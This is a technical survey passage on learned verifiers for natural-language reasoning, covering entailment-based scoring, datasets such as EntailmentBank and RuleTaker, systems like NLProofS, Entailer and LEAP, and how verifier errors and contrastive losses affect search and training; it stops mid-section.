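# Learned verifiers for multi-step reasoning in natural language: how they are trained and how they fail

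## What a verifier of natural-language reasoning is asked to judge

A learned verifier is a machine-learning model that reads reasoning written in ordinary language and returns a score for whether the reasoning is correct. Interest in these models has grown along with large language models, which write arguments many steps long and make mistakes that are easy to miss. A proof checker can settle whether an argument in a formal language is valid by applying fixed rules to each line, but no equivalent exists for ordinary English. A verifier instead learns from examples, so its score is a prediction that can be wrong.

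Verifiers differ in what their scores predict, and the differences are easiest to see in a small example. *Explicit Planning Helps Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the task with a proof about eagles. The proof starts from a *theory*, the set of statements taken as given, and aims at a *goal*, the statement to prove, which here is "Eagles are carnivores." Each *deduction* is a new statement drawn from earlier ones, and the deductions in order form a *chain*.

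| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carnivores only eat animals. | theory |
| 2 | Eagles eat rabbits. | theory |
| 3 | Rabbits are animals. | theory |
| 4 | Eagles do not eat plants. | theory |
| 5 | Eagles eat animals. | deduced from 2 and 3 |
| 6 | Eagles only eat animals. | deduced from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Eagles are carnivores. | deduced from 1 and 6 |

Only line 5 follows under strict logic, though most readers would accept the whole argument. Line 6 needs the unstated premise that everything an eagle eats is either a plant or an animal, and some foods, such as mushrooms, are neither. Line 7 relies on the converse of line 1. Even if all carnivores eat only animals, it does not follow that everything that eats only animals is a carnivore. Line 7 does follow if the reader takes line 1 as a definition of "carnivore", as most people probably do.

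### Step validity, goal entailment and proof

A verifier may be asked to judge any of three things about a chain of reasoning. *Step validity* is whether a deduction follows from the premises it cites. *Goal entailment* is whether a given deduction, if true, makes the goal true. The third, which users of the reasoning normally want to know, is whether the whole chain proves the goal from the theory.

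The first two judgments can easily differ. Take a theory with three statements (Greta is a heron; every heron is a bird; every bird has feathers) and the goal "Greta can fly." One chain deduces that Greta is a bird, and then that Greta has feathers. Both steps are valid, but neither deduction entails the goal, since penguins are feathered birds that can't fly. Another chain deduces that Greta is a bird and, from that, that Greta flies south every winter. The last statement entails the goal, but the step that produced it is invalid because nothing in the theory mentions flight. For the same reason, no valid chain can prove the goal, which makes it a *non-provable goal*. A verifier that compares only the last line with the goal will probably still give the second chain a high score.

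Real verifiers have these partial views. The verifier in LEAP (Zhao et al.) takes one statement and the goal as input, so it cannot determine where the statement came from. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) introduces NLProofS, whose verifier takes the premises and conclusion of a single step as input and does not judge whether the step helps reach the goal.

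Proofs often fail because of valid steps that don't help reach the conclusion. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, call a valid step "misleading" if it starts from premises in the correct proof and then leaves that proof. For example, given that Fae is a carnivore, that carnivores are mammals and that no carnivore is herbivorous, the step to "Fae is a mammal" is valid but doesn't help prove that Fae is not herbivorous. The GPT-3 models they tested were good at producing valid individual steps, but they had trouble choosing the right one when several were available, and after a wrong choice they often never got back to the goal.

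A chain proves its goal if an unbroken path of valid steps leads from the theory to a statement that entails the goal. Saparov and He's basic definition of a correct proof allows the chain to contain invalid steps outside that path. The path must also begin in the theory, a requirement that Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call groundedness and distinguish from validity. If the source text gives 1955 as the year of Einstein's death, a step that puts it in 1965 is ungrounded. If the earlier steps give only his birth year, 1879, and his age at death, 76, the same step is an invalid inference.

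Lee and Hockenmaier also distinguish validity from *utility*, which is whether a step contributes to reaching the correct final answer. Many verifiers for mathematics learn utility, because answer keys are cheaper than step-by-step annotation. But a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong argument. They cite ProcessBench, a test set of worked solutions with the errors marked, where invalid solutions with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. A verifier trained to predict correct answers should score those solutions highly, so its score would mislead anyone who took it as a judgement of the argument.

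### Natural language inference

Step validity and goal entailment can both be framed as questions about a pair of texts, and researchers had a tool for such questions before they had verifiers. *Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of deciding how one text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. An NLI classifier takes the pair as input and outputs a probability for each of three labels, with the probabilities summing to one. Under the conventional definitions, which *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) restates, the label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely incorrect, and "neutral" otherwise.

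The entailment classifier needs no new components to work as a verifier. With lines 2 and 3 of the eagle proof as the premise and line 5 as the hypothesis, the entailment probability scores step validity. With line 5 as the premise and the goal as the hypothesis, it scores goal entailment. Zhao and colleagues start from such a classifier and treat "entails" as "proves", though they note in a footnote that the two are not exactly the same.

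In logic, a theory entails a statement if the statement is true in every possible case in which the theory is true. Entailment in NLI is looser, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) sort it into several grades in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. "Tom is tall and thin" *formally* entails "Tom is tall", whatever the adjectives mean. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only *semantically*, through the meanings of the words. "Some students managed to pass the exam" only suggests that some did not, though an annotator may well mark this as entailment.

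The annotators decide what counts as entailment, an arrangement Arkoudas and Batzoglou call "entailment by democracy". The organisers of the first shared task on the problem, in 2005, asked only whether a human reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this standard as strictly looser than logical entailment. It is also looser than "definitely correct", so the field's definitions do not quite agree. According to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), some critics think "entailment" is the wrong word for the task.

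The loose standard is sensible for understanding everyday text. The linguist Christopher Manning argued in 2006 for judging by what careful, informed people would happily infer, without involving semanticists. But the standard causes two problems in a chain of reasoning. First, if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, but the same is not true of "most likely true". Five independent steps that each hold with probability 0.9 all hold together with probability of only about 0.59. Second, Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that people make systematic errors of reasoning, so a model can do well on human-labelled data by reproducing those errors.

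### Three datasets

Which notion of entailment a verifier learns depends on its data, and most of the early experiments draw on three collections.

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a dataset of 1,840 proof trees with 5,881 steps in total. Each tree shows how the answer to a grade-school science question follows from simple facts, and the eagle proof is one of these trees. The "expert" annotators who wrote them were three graduate and undergraduate students trained in the task. They spent about 20 minutes on each question, and a second annotator reviewed each step. They were told to write conclusions that "a person would typically infer", so the loose standard is part of the design. The dataset even recognises, as one of its inference types, the kind of inference that makes line 7 of the eagle proof doubtful: a compound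 consists of two or more elements chemically combined, sodium chloride consists of two elements chemically combined, therefore sodium chloride is a compound.

Lee, Liu and colleagues tried to measure how many of the steps in EntailmentBank are logically valid. They had models translate each step's premises and conclusion into first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some", and then ran an automatic theorem prover. The prover could recover 2.9% of the entailments with translations by GPT-4o, and 7.4% with translations by a model they had trained for the task. Much of the loss happens in translation. For example, if one sentence becomes a formula about "ash clouds" and the next a formula about "ash", the prover cannot connect them. When the prover could use any of 16 candidate translations of each sentence, the figure for their own translator rose to 32.8%.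 The low initial figures therefore don't show that more than 90% of the steps are invalid, and the true share of strictly valid steps remains unknown.

EntailmentBank is also limited as training data for a verifier because it contains only good proofs. Invalid steps and non-provable goals have to come from another source.

RuleTaker, introduced by Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, uses no human judgement. A program generates a random theory of up to 16 facts and 9 rules, works out everything that follows, and then uses templates to turn the result into stilted English. For example, Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, so Bob is green. The labels are exact under a *closed-world assumption*, which counts any fact that the theory does not establish as false. If nothing in the theory makes Bob kind, "Bob is kind"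 is labelled false and "Bob is not kind" is labelled true, although neither follows in ordinary logic.

Saparov and He's dataset, PrOntoQA, is synthetic as well. Each problem describes a small hierarchy of categories and asks whether some individual has a given property, and every proof uses a single rule (all cats are carnivores, Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore). The sentences are simple enough for a program to translate back into logic, so it can check a model's written reasoning one step at a time. In the version that later experiments use most, the categories are fictional creatures such as the wumpus, so a model has to reason from the problem's description and can't rely on facts it may have learned in training, such as that cats are carnivores.

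### What the errors cost

A verifier accepts a piece of reasoning, or a goal, when its score is above a chosen threshold. An accepted example is a *true positive* if the reasoning is valid or the goal is provable, and a *false positive* if not. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC) summarises performance over all thresholds. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, and a verifier with an excellent AUROC can still produce far too many false positives at a badly chosen threshold.

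How much a verifier's mistake matters depends on what the verifier is used for. In the simplest use, a language model writes many complete attempts at a problem and the verifier picks one to submit. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) distinguishes ranking the attempts against each other from accepting or rejecting each on its own. With ranking, the scores can all be too high without doing harm, as long as the best attempt scores highest. With accept-or-reject, false positives limit the success rate, however many attempts the model makes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that if the system submits a random accepted attempt, its success rate levels off at the verifier's precision, the share of accepted attempts that are correct.

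Suppose a system can keep drawing attempts until the verifier accepts one. If one attempt in five is correct, and the verifier accepts 60% of the correct attempts and 10% of the wrong ones, then out of 100 attempts it accepts 12 correct and 8 wrong, so the success rate can't exceed 60%. Accepting every correct attempt would raise that limit to only 71%, while rejecting every wrong one would raise it to 100%, even if the verifier still rejected two in five correct attempts.

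In a guided search, the verifier scores unfinished solutions. At each step the language model proposes several continuations, and only the few with the highest scores are kept. Wrong rejections are much more serious here, because a search that drops every sound beginning can no longer produce a sound solution. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared guided search with plain repeated sampling on two sets of mathematics problems. Guided search solved more problems when each method could produce only one complete solution, and fewer when each could produce 32. For the type of verifier they examined most closely, between 77% and 89% of failed searches had discarded every promising path at some step. They counted a path as promising if at least one continuation from it reached the correct answer, which is again a test of utility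 rather than validity.

The remaining use is as a reward in training, where a language model produces solutions and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of solution more likely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats this as the primary role of reward models, with selection and search as further applications. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed how noisy accept-or-reject rewards affect one popular training method. In their model, the direction of learning depends only on whether the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate. If it does, wrong solutions die out, provided the model sometimes finds a correct one, and noise only slows learning. Wrong solutions take over if the false positive rate is higher. They saw the same reversal when they trained a small model on Python programming tasks with artificially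 corrupted rewards.

By that analysis, the verifier in the example above, whose errors held selection to 60%, would be good enough to train a model towards perfect accuracy, since 60% minus 10% is well above zero. This seems implausible for a learned verifier.

The result assumes that every wrong solution is equally likely to be accepted, but real verifiers accept some kinds of wrong solution more often than others. Iyengar found that at least six of eight language models acting as judges accepted a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark. If a verifier accepts some kind of bad argument more often than it accepts good ones, the difference in acceptance rates is negative for that kind, even if the average difference is positive, and training will produce more of those arguments.

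## Training experiments: verifiers that score single proof steps

Researchers first trained verifiers of single proof steps to fix a problem with proof *generators*, language models that read a theory and a goal and write the deductions that connect them. Dalvi and colleagues released the first generator for EntailmentBank, EntailmentWriter, alongside the dataset. It takes the goal as input and writes the whole proof in one pass, and its deductions often include information from the goal that doesn't follow from their premises.

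Yang and colleagues give an example in which the goal is "The next new moon will occur on June 30." The premises are that a new moon is a phase of the moon, and that a phase occurs 28 days after the last time it occurred. EntailmentWriter concluded that the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2. June 2 is the date it needs to reach the goal, but neither premise mentions June.

Dalvi and colleagues checked 100 steps from EntailmentWriter's imperfect proofs and found only 30 correct. In 47% of the incorrect steps, the conclusion didn't follow from the cited premises, and in 41% it just repeated one of them.

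### Hiding the goal

The obvious fix is to withhold the goal from the model that writes the deductions. *FaiRR* (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, 2022) did this for RuleTaker with three separate models. One picks a rule, another picks the facts to apply it to, and the third writes a conclusion from the chosen rule and facts alone. Because the third model never receives the goal, the goal can't bias its conclusion.

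A generator that isn't given the goal can produce endless valid deductions unrelated to it. Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, measured how much this matters in their system, SCSearch, where the generator writes a statement that follows from two others and a search procedure decides which pairs to try. A search that tried the earliest pairs first reached 33.5% of the provable goals when the theory contained only the necessary premises, but 5.3% when irrelevant statements were added to bring the theory up to 25 statements. Twenty-five statements make 300 pairs, and the search had to stop after 20 steps.

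To solve this, they trained a second model to rank the pairs. The positive examples were the premises of real EntailmentBank steps, and the negatives were the same premises with one replaced by a random statement. In the harder setting, the search reached 47.4% of goals when this model also had the goal as input and only 7.9% when it didn't, so nearly all of the benefit came from including the goal. Training the generator on about 120,000 additional examples derived from Wikipedia brought the figure to 52.9%.

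The ranking model scores steps only for usefulness. It runs before the conclusion exists, so it can't judge whether the conclusion follows. A separate NLI classifier compares each new deduction with the goal and ends the search when the deduction seems to entail it. Bostrom and colleagues set a high threshold for this classifier to avoid false positives. On 150 hand-labelled examples, 95.8% of the deductions it accepted entailed the goal, but it missed about a third of the deductions that entailed the goal.

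SCSearch doesn't check whether steps are valid, so their validity depends entirely on the generator. Three annotators, who didn't know which system had produced each step, judged 82.3% of SCSearch's steps valid, compared with 65.0% for a generator of the EntailmentWriter type. Extra training data explains part of that gap, since SCSearch scored 74.0% without it. Many of the remaining errors came from combining statements that don't belong together. For example, from "Earthquake can change the earth's surface" and "In a short amount of time is similar to rapidly", the generator produced the conclusion that earthquakes change the surface rapidly.

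### Showing the goal and checking each step

Yang and colleagues took the opposite approach in NLProofS. Their generator receives the goal, the theory and the proof so far, and proposes several next steps. A separate verifier then scores each proposal without access to the goal, so a conclusion about June 2 gets no credit for leading to a goal about June 30.

The verifier is RoBERTa, a pretrained text model from 2019, fine-tuned to classify steps as valid or invalid. It reads the premises in random order, followed by the conclusion, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The positive examples are steps from the datasets' proofs. Yang and colleagues made the negative examples automatically by altering those steps. The table shows each alteration applied to the first step of the eagle proof.

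| Alteration | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None (positive example) | Eagles eat rabbits. Rabbits are animals. | Eagles eat animals. |
| Remove a premise | Eagles eat rabbits. | Eagles eat animals. |
| Replace a premise with a similar but irrelevant statement | Eagles eat rabbits. Rabbits eat plants. | Eagles eat animals. |
| Copy a premise as the conclusion (EntailmentBank only) | Eagles eat rabbits. Rabbits are animals. | Eagles eat rabbits. |
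| Negate the conclusion (RuleTaker only) | Eagles eat rabbits. Rabbits are animals. | Eagles do not eat animals. |

The copied premise is an odd negative example, because a statement always follows from premises that include it. Yang and colleagues describe such a step as "technically valid but not useful". They included it because generators often copy a premise when they can't find a real inference. But the label "invalid" then covers two faults, so a low score may mean either that the conclusion doesn't follow or that it adds nothing. A later system, *SEER* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024), separates these faults by training its generator with a penalty of 1 for a wrong step and 0.5 for a step that the final proof doesn't use.

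Removing a premise to create a negative example can leave a step that is still valid by EntailmentBank's loose standard, since most adults would infer that eagles eat animals from "Eagles eat rabbits" alone. This is probably common, because the annotators tried to include all the knowledge that a young child would need. Training on such negatives should make the verifier stricter about unstated premises than the annotators were. That may well be desirable in a proof checker, but the resulting score matches neither strict logic nor the annotators' standard.

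### From step scores to a proof score

NLProofS scores each proof step by averaging the verifier's score and the likelihood that the generator assigned to the step. A step with a generator likelihood near 1 can therefore score almost 0.5 even if the verifier gives it zero.

To score a whole proof, NLProofS first gives every statement in the theory a score of 1. Each deduction then gets the lowest of its step score and the scores of its premises:

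score(deduction) = min(step score, score of premise 1, score of premise 2, …)

The proof score is the score of the goal. Here is the calculation for the eagle proof, with invented scores from the generator and verifier:

| Deduction | Generator | Verifier | Step score | Lowest premise score | Deduction's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Eagles eat animals. (from 2 and 3) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
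| 6. Eagles only eat animals. (from 4 and 5) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 7. Eagles are carnivores. (from 1 and 6) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Under this rule, a proof's score is the score of its weakest step, which here is the doubtful inference in line 6. NLProofS starts from the generator's first complete proof and repeatedly has the generator propose further steps from different partial proofs. If it finds another way to derive "Eagles only eat animals" with a score of 0.80, it replaces the old step, and the proof score rises to 0.80. A better derivation of line 5 alone would leave the proof score at 0.65. The search ends when a round of proposals improves nothing.

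The minimum rule also prevents circular proofs. A deduction can never score higher than any of its premises, so a step that leads back to an earlier statement can't raise that statement's score. The search only makes changes that raise a score, so it never makes that step. Yang and colleagues chose the rule for its simplicity and left other ways of combining scores to future work.

### How much the verifier helped

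In the EntailmentBank setting with irrelevant statements, NLProofS reproduced the dataset's proof exactly for 33.3% of the test questions. The previous best was 27.7%, from *METGEN* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which used separate modules for different types of inference.

The verifier accounted for less than half of the improvement. Without its score, NLProofS got 31.9%, which is 1.4 points lower, or about five proofs out of 340. Results varied by about as much between training runs. Writing the proof one step at a time mattered more. Yang and colleagues' own one-pass generator scored 27.1%, while their stepwise generator scored 31.8% without search.

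When the search used only the verifier's score and not the generator's, the result fell to 29.7%, below the stepwise generator with no search. A likely reason is that a search guided only by validity will select a clearly valid step that leads away from the dataset's proof over a slightly less certain one that belongs to it.

Exact matching is a poor measure of validity because it marks a valid proof wrong if its steps are arranged differently from the reference proof. In the easier setting without irrelevant statements, Dalvi and colleagues judged 58% of a sample of 50 EntailmentWriter proofs correct, while exact matching gave about 36%. Yang and colleagues therefore also labelled by hand 100 steps from each of three systems. They judged 43% of steps valid for EntailmentWriter, 65% for their stepwise generator without search, and 77% for the full NLProofS.

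The rise from 65% to 77% is the most direct evidence that the verifier made the reasoning more valid, but it is not conclusive. Two equally good systems would show a gap that large about 6% of the time in samples of this size.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a better verifier would help by building an "oracle" verifier, which always gave the top score to steps from the dataset's proof. It raised exact matches by only 0.8 points, while an oracle generator, which always included the correct next steps among its proposals, raised them by 29.2 points. A verifier can only score the steps that the generator proposes, and often none of them was correct. Adding the oracle verifier to the oracle generator raised exact matches by another 8.9 points. The oracle verifier was still imperfect, because it left the scores of all other steps unchanged, including any invalid ones that the trained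 verifier had scored too highly.

### Why false goals change the result

On RuleTaker, NLProofS answered 99.3% of questions correctly. Removing the verifier's score lowered this to 67.0%, while removing the generator's score did not change it.

The two datasets differ in whether false goals occur. Every goal in EntailmentBank is provable, so a system only has to choose which proof to give, and it isn't penalized for scoring proofs of false statements highly. Yang and colleagues used a version of RuleTaker in which a statement can be true, false or undecided, and the system has to classify it.

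To decide whether a statement is true, NLProofS tries to prove both the statement and its negation, which it forms by adding "I don't think" to the front. A simple classifier then compares the two proof scores. This works only if proofs of false statements get low scores. The generator was trained only on valid proofs, so it will write something that looks like a proof for almost any goal, and nothing in its training teaches it to give that text a low likelihood. The verifier can reject such text because it was trained on invalid steps.

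This failure is clear in the results for the simplest questions, where the theory settles the statement without any deduction. Without the verifier's score, NLProofS cited the right fact for 98.9% of these questions but answered only 55.6% of them correctly. It probably cited the same fact as proof of both the statement and its negation, and had no good way to choose between the two.

The verifier mainly corrected errors caused by showing the generator the goal. Sanyal and colleagues' system, which hides the goal when writing conclusions, had already reached 99.2% on the same test. Training a verifier on RuleTaker is also easy because its templated sentences vary little and negating a valid conclusion always produces an invalid step.

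A system can reject false goals without reasoning validly or checking any steps. Bostrom and colleagues mixed EntailmentBank's goals with false ones taken from other questions, and trained a one-pass generator to begin its output with a true-or-false flag. The flag separated true goals from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for SCSearch, although the generator's steps were valid much less often. Yang and colleagues found the test too easy. A plain classifier trained on it scored almost 100% because the false goals shared few words with the theory. Whether such a test measures step checking therefore depends on how the false goals are chosen.

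### Learning from real mistakes

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, collected mistakes that a generator actually made, unlike the automatic negatives in NLProofS. They first trained a generator only on EntailmentBank's valid steps and had it write one-step proofs of the wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions. Each of these proofs should contain a fault somewhere. In one of them, the premises were that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs, and the conclusion was that a rabbit has six legs.

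The inference in that proof is valid, but the second premise is faulty. Tafjord and colleagues wanted their verifier to distinguish faulty premises from invalid inferences, so they had crowdworkers judge the two separately. When judging the inference, the workers had to assume that all the premises were true. At least three people labelled each proof, producing 7,013 labelled premises and 3,391 labelled inferences, a mixture of good and bad examples.

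Entailer is not given a theory, so it must judge both whether each premise is true and whether the premises entail the answer. A single language model with 11 billion parameters proposes premises for a candidate answer from its own knowledge and gives a score for each judgment. The proof score is the product of all these scores, so every doubtful part lowers it, whereas NLProofS uses only the lowest score. Multiplying the three step scores in the eagle example would give 0.53 instead of 0.65. Entailer then tries to prove each premise in the same way, and keeps the longer proof only if it scores higher than the model's direct confidence in the premise.

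This didn't make the answers noticeably more accurate. On OBQA, a set of school science questions, Entailer chose the right answer 75.2% of the time, as often as the same model did when it scored the answers directly. On a second set, QuaRTz, Entailer was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 74.1% for direct scoring.

Entailer's benefit was in its explanations. Six people judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of its proofs, compared with 34% of explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system. But they saw only one-step proofs of correct answers, which are presumably the easiest to get right. Tafjord and colleagues also didn't use Entailer without its verifier as a baseline, because they said it would necessarily do worse. That seems likely, but without that comparison we don't know how much of the advantage over Macaw is due to the verifier.

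Entailer's mistakes help explain why NLProofS includes training examples that label copied premises as invalid. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got right when answering directly but wrong when using proofs. In a third of them, the model had accepted a false premise, and in nearly half, the reasoning was at fault. The most common reasoning fault, found in 20% of all the cases, was a near-tautology, where one premise almost restated the conclusion. The conclusion of such a step does follow, so a verifier of validity should accept it. The NLProofS labels are therefore logically wrong, though they target a real weakness.

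### What replaced them

These systems are now mainly of historical interest. Chen and colleagues had outperformed NLProofS on exact matching by 2024, and researchers have largely moved from short proofs over a fixed theory to the long solutions that language models write. The usual verifier for these solutions is a *process reward model*, which scores each step given the problem and the earlier steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a generative kind, which writes an analysis of each step before scoring it. The verifier in *VeryTrace* (2026) may be the closest successor to the one in NLProofS. It is a language model that receives an explicit list of premises and judges whether a single deduction follows from them.

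The newer scorers still have to deal with steps that are correct but don't advance the solution. The verifier in *PRISM* (2026) gives these steps a separate mark. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, use two models, one to score whether a step is correct and the other to predict whether the solution so far will lead to the right answer. They point out that a model can earn high step scores by restating the problem or listing its constraints, without getting closer to a solution.

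Small classifiers are still used where the task is to compare one claim with a short piece of evidence. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) compares an NLI classifier with a much larger prompted model on 56 such pairs. Each matched the human labels 84% of the time, so the final system uses the classifier, which needs less compute.

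## Training experiments: provable against non-provable goals

NLProofS and Entailer learned to reject bad steps. A verifier can also learn from goals that the theory doesn't support. The system searches for a proof of such a goal, and training then lowers the verifier's score for whatever the search found. Zhao and colleagues did this with LEAP, whose verifier compares a single statement with the goal. They started with an ordinary NLI classifier, found that a search could produce false proofs that it scored highly, and retrained it on those proofs.

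### How LEAP builds and scores a proof

LEAP alternates between two models. A selection model reads the goal and the theory and picks two premises. A deduction model reads only those two premises and writes a new statement, which joins the theory for the next round. In most of the experiments, both models are versions of T5-small (a language model with 60 million parameters) trained on EntailmentBank's human-written proofs.

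The verifier is DeBERTa, a pretrained text model fine-tuned on MNLI, a standard collection of NLI examples. It gives each deduction a probability of entailing the goal, and the proof score is the highest of these:

proof score = max over all deductions of P(deduction entails the goal)

LEAP scores a proof by its most promising statement, whereas NLProofS uses the weakest step. Line 7 of the eagle proof repeats the goal word for word, so LEAP would give the proof a score close to 1 even if lines 5 and 6 were nonsense.

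LEAP keeps up to five partial chains at a time. The base version ranks them by the probability the two T5 models assign to their selections and deductions. It uses the verifier only to choose among the finished chains.

The drawback is that a probable selection may lead nowhere. Zhao and colleagues therefore added *look-ahead*. For each candidate selection, LEAP runs the base system a few steps further, scores every imagined deduction against the goal, and adjusts the selection's score:

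new score = log-probability of the selection + 10 × log(highest entailment probability found by looking ahead)

It adjusts the scores of candidate deductions in the same way, with a weight of 0.5 instead of 10. The weight of 10 gives the verifier a lot of influence. If looking ahead from one selection finds a deduction with an entailment probability of 0.93, and the best from a rival selection is 0.57, the rival ranks higher only when the selection model assigns it more than about 130 times the probability. Look-ahead also increases the average time per goal from 2.8 seconds to 31.

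### Look-ahead finds false proofs

Zhao and colleagues tested LEAP on EntailmentBank's test theories, giving each theory one provable goal and one non-provable goal borrowed from another question. To make the borrowed goals difficult, they trained a T5 model to write goals for theories, and chose for each theory the borrowed goal to which this model assigned the highest probability.

The experiments measured accuracy on each kind of goal at every threshold between 0 and 1 and computed the area under the resulting curve. Look-ahead raised the area from 0.42 to 0.86 for provable goals but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.54 for non-provable goals.

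The area for provable goals equals their average proof score, because a goal with a score of 0.7, for example, passes 70% of the possible thresholds. For non-provable goals, the area is one minus their average score. Look-ahead therefore roughly doubled both averages, from 0.42 to 0.86 for provable goals and from 0.22 to 0.46 for non-provable goals.

Look-ahead still made LEAP much better at distinguishing provable from non-provable goals, raising its AUROC from 0.56, barely above chance, to 0.87. But look-ahead also made false positives more common at any given threshold.

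The theory about Greta the heron shows how this can happen. Its goal, "Greta can fly", is non-provable. The deduction model has no access to the goal, so its most probable output might be something harmless, such as "Greta has feathers." But look-ahead considers several possible deductions. If one of them is "Greta flies south every winter", the verifier gives it a high score and LEAP keeps it. The goal has then shaped the deduction through the verifier's score. Hiding the goal from the generator, as FaiRR does, therefore offers less protection when a search picks among the generator's outputs by how close they come to the goal.

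The verifier can also misjudge a valid deduction. Zhao and colleagues warn that it may mistake a large overlap in wording for entailment. Because the proof score is a maximum, one such mistake anywhere in the chain is enough to produce a false positive, and a wider search makes such a mistake more likely. In a pilot experiment, keeping more partial chains tended to raise accuracy on provable goals and lower it on non-provable ones, though the changes were small.

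### The contrastive loss

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues retrained the verifier on pairs of examples. The good example was a provable goal with a random deduction from its human-written proof. For the bad example, they took the goal of another question, had LEAP search for a proof of it with look-ahead, and drew a random deduction from the chain LEAP found.

Let *p* be the verifier's score for the good example and *q* its score for the bad one. The contrastive part of the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

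loss = log( q / (p + q) )

This equals −log(1 + p/q), so the loss depends only on the ratio of the two scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give a loss of about −0.75, and so do scores of 0.09 and 0.08. But with a threshold of 0.5, the verifier would accept both examples in the first case and neither in the second.

This property is common to contrastive losses. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018), which Zhao and colleagues cite for their loss, analyses a standard version that minimises −log(p / (p + q)) and proves that, under certain conditions, it recovers the correct probabilities of an input's possible labels. But those probabilities depend only on the labels' relative scores, so multiplying all the scores for one input by the same factor doesn't change them. The proof also assumes that the negative examples are sampled at random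 from a known distribution, whereas LEAP's come from a search for high scores.

An alternative is to train the verifier on each example separately, as NLProofS does by classifying steps as valid or invalid. This directly penalises low scores for good examples, so the verifier can't reduce the loss by scoring everything low.

### A possible cause of drift

LEAP's loss also differs from the standard one in how strongly it changes the scores during training, and the difference is largest when the bad example already has a low score. Both losses fall as p/q rises, so they rank any two verifiers the same way on a given pair.

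To see this, consider the *logit* of the bad example, the unbounded number that the model converts into the score *q*. Raising the logit slightly changes *q* at a rate of q(1 − q). By the chain rule, the gradients of the two losses with respect to this logit are

LEAP: p(1 − q) / (p + q)

standard: q(1 − q) / (p + q)

As *q* approaches 0, LEAP's gradient tends to 1 and the standard gradient tends to 0. The table shows the gradients when *p* is 0.9.

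| Score of the bad example (*q*) | Gradient of LEAP's loss | Gradient of the standard loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The standard loss has little effect on a bad example once its score is low, whereas LEAP's loss pushes the score down harder the lower it gets, and never stops because it has no lower limit. Many of the bad examples probably start with low scores, because LEAP draws them at random from a false proof, and only one statement in the chain has to score highly for the verifier to accept that proof. Much of the training then goes into lowering scores that were already low.

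This would be harmless if training could change each score separately, but the same parameters produce all of them. Suppose that training lowers the logits of both examples by 3. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 become about 0.31 and 0.17. LEAP's loss improves from −0.75 to −1.05, even though the verifier now rejects a good example that it used to accept. The standard loss also rewards this kind of shift, but its reward disappears as *q* approaches 0, while the reward from LEAP's loss does not.

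A similar problem is well known in *unlearning*, the attempt to make a language model forget part of its training data. The simplest method trains the model to lower the log-probability of the unwanted text. LEAP's loss contains the same kind of term, since it is approximately log q − log p when *q* is small. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this unlearning method soon ruins a model's other abilities, until it writes gibberish. They attributed the collapse to a gradient that doesn't fade for text the model has already forgotten. In a simplified setting, they proved that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of training steps, but only logarithmically with their alternative loss, which has a lower limit and a fading gradient.

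LEAP's loss may therefore cause the verifier to drift from its original judgements, but this explanation is untested. An experiment could test it directly by training the same verifier with each loss and no other safeguard, then comparing how far the two versions drift.

### Holding the verifier near its pretrained scores

Zhao and colleagues did include a safeguard, a second term in the loss that penalises the verifier for changing its score on the good example. Let *p₀* be the score that a frozen copy of the original verifier gives. The penalty is the cross-entropy between the old score and the new one:

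penalty = −p₀ log p − (1 − p₀) log(1 − p)

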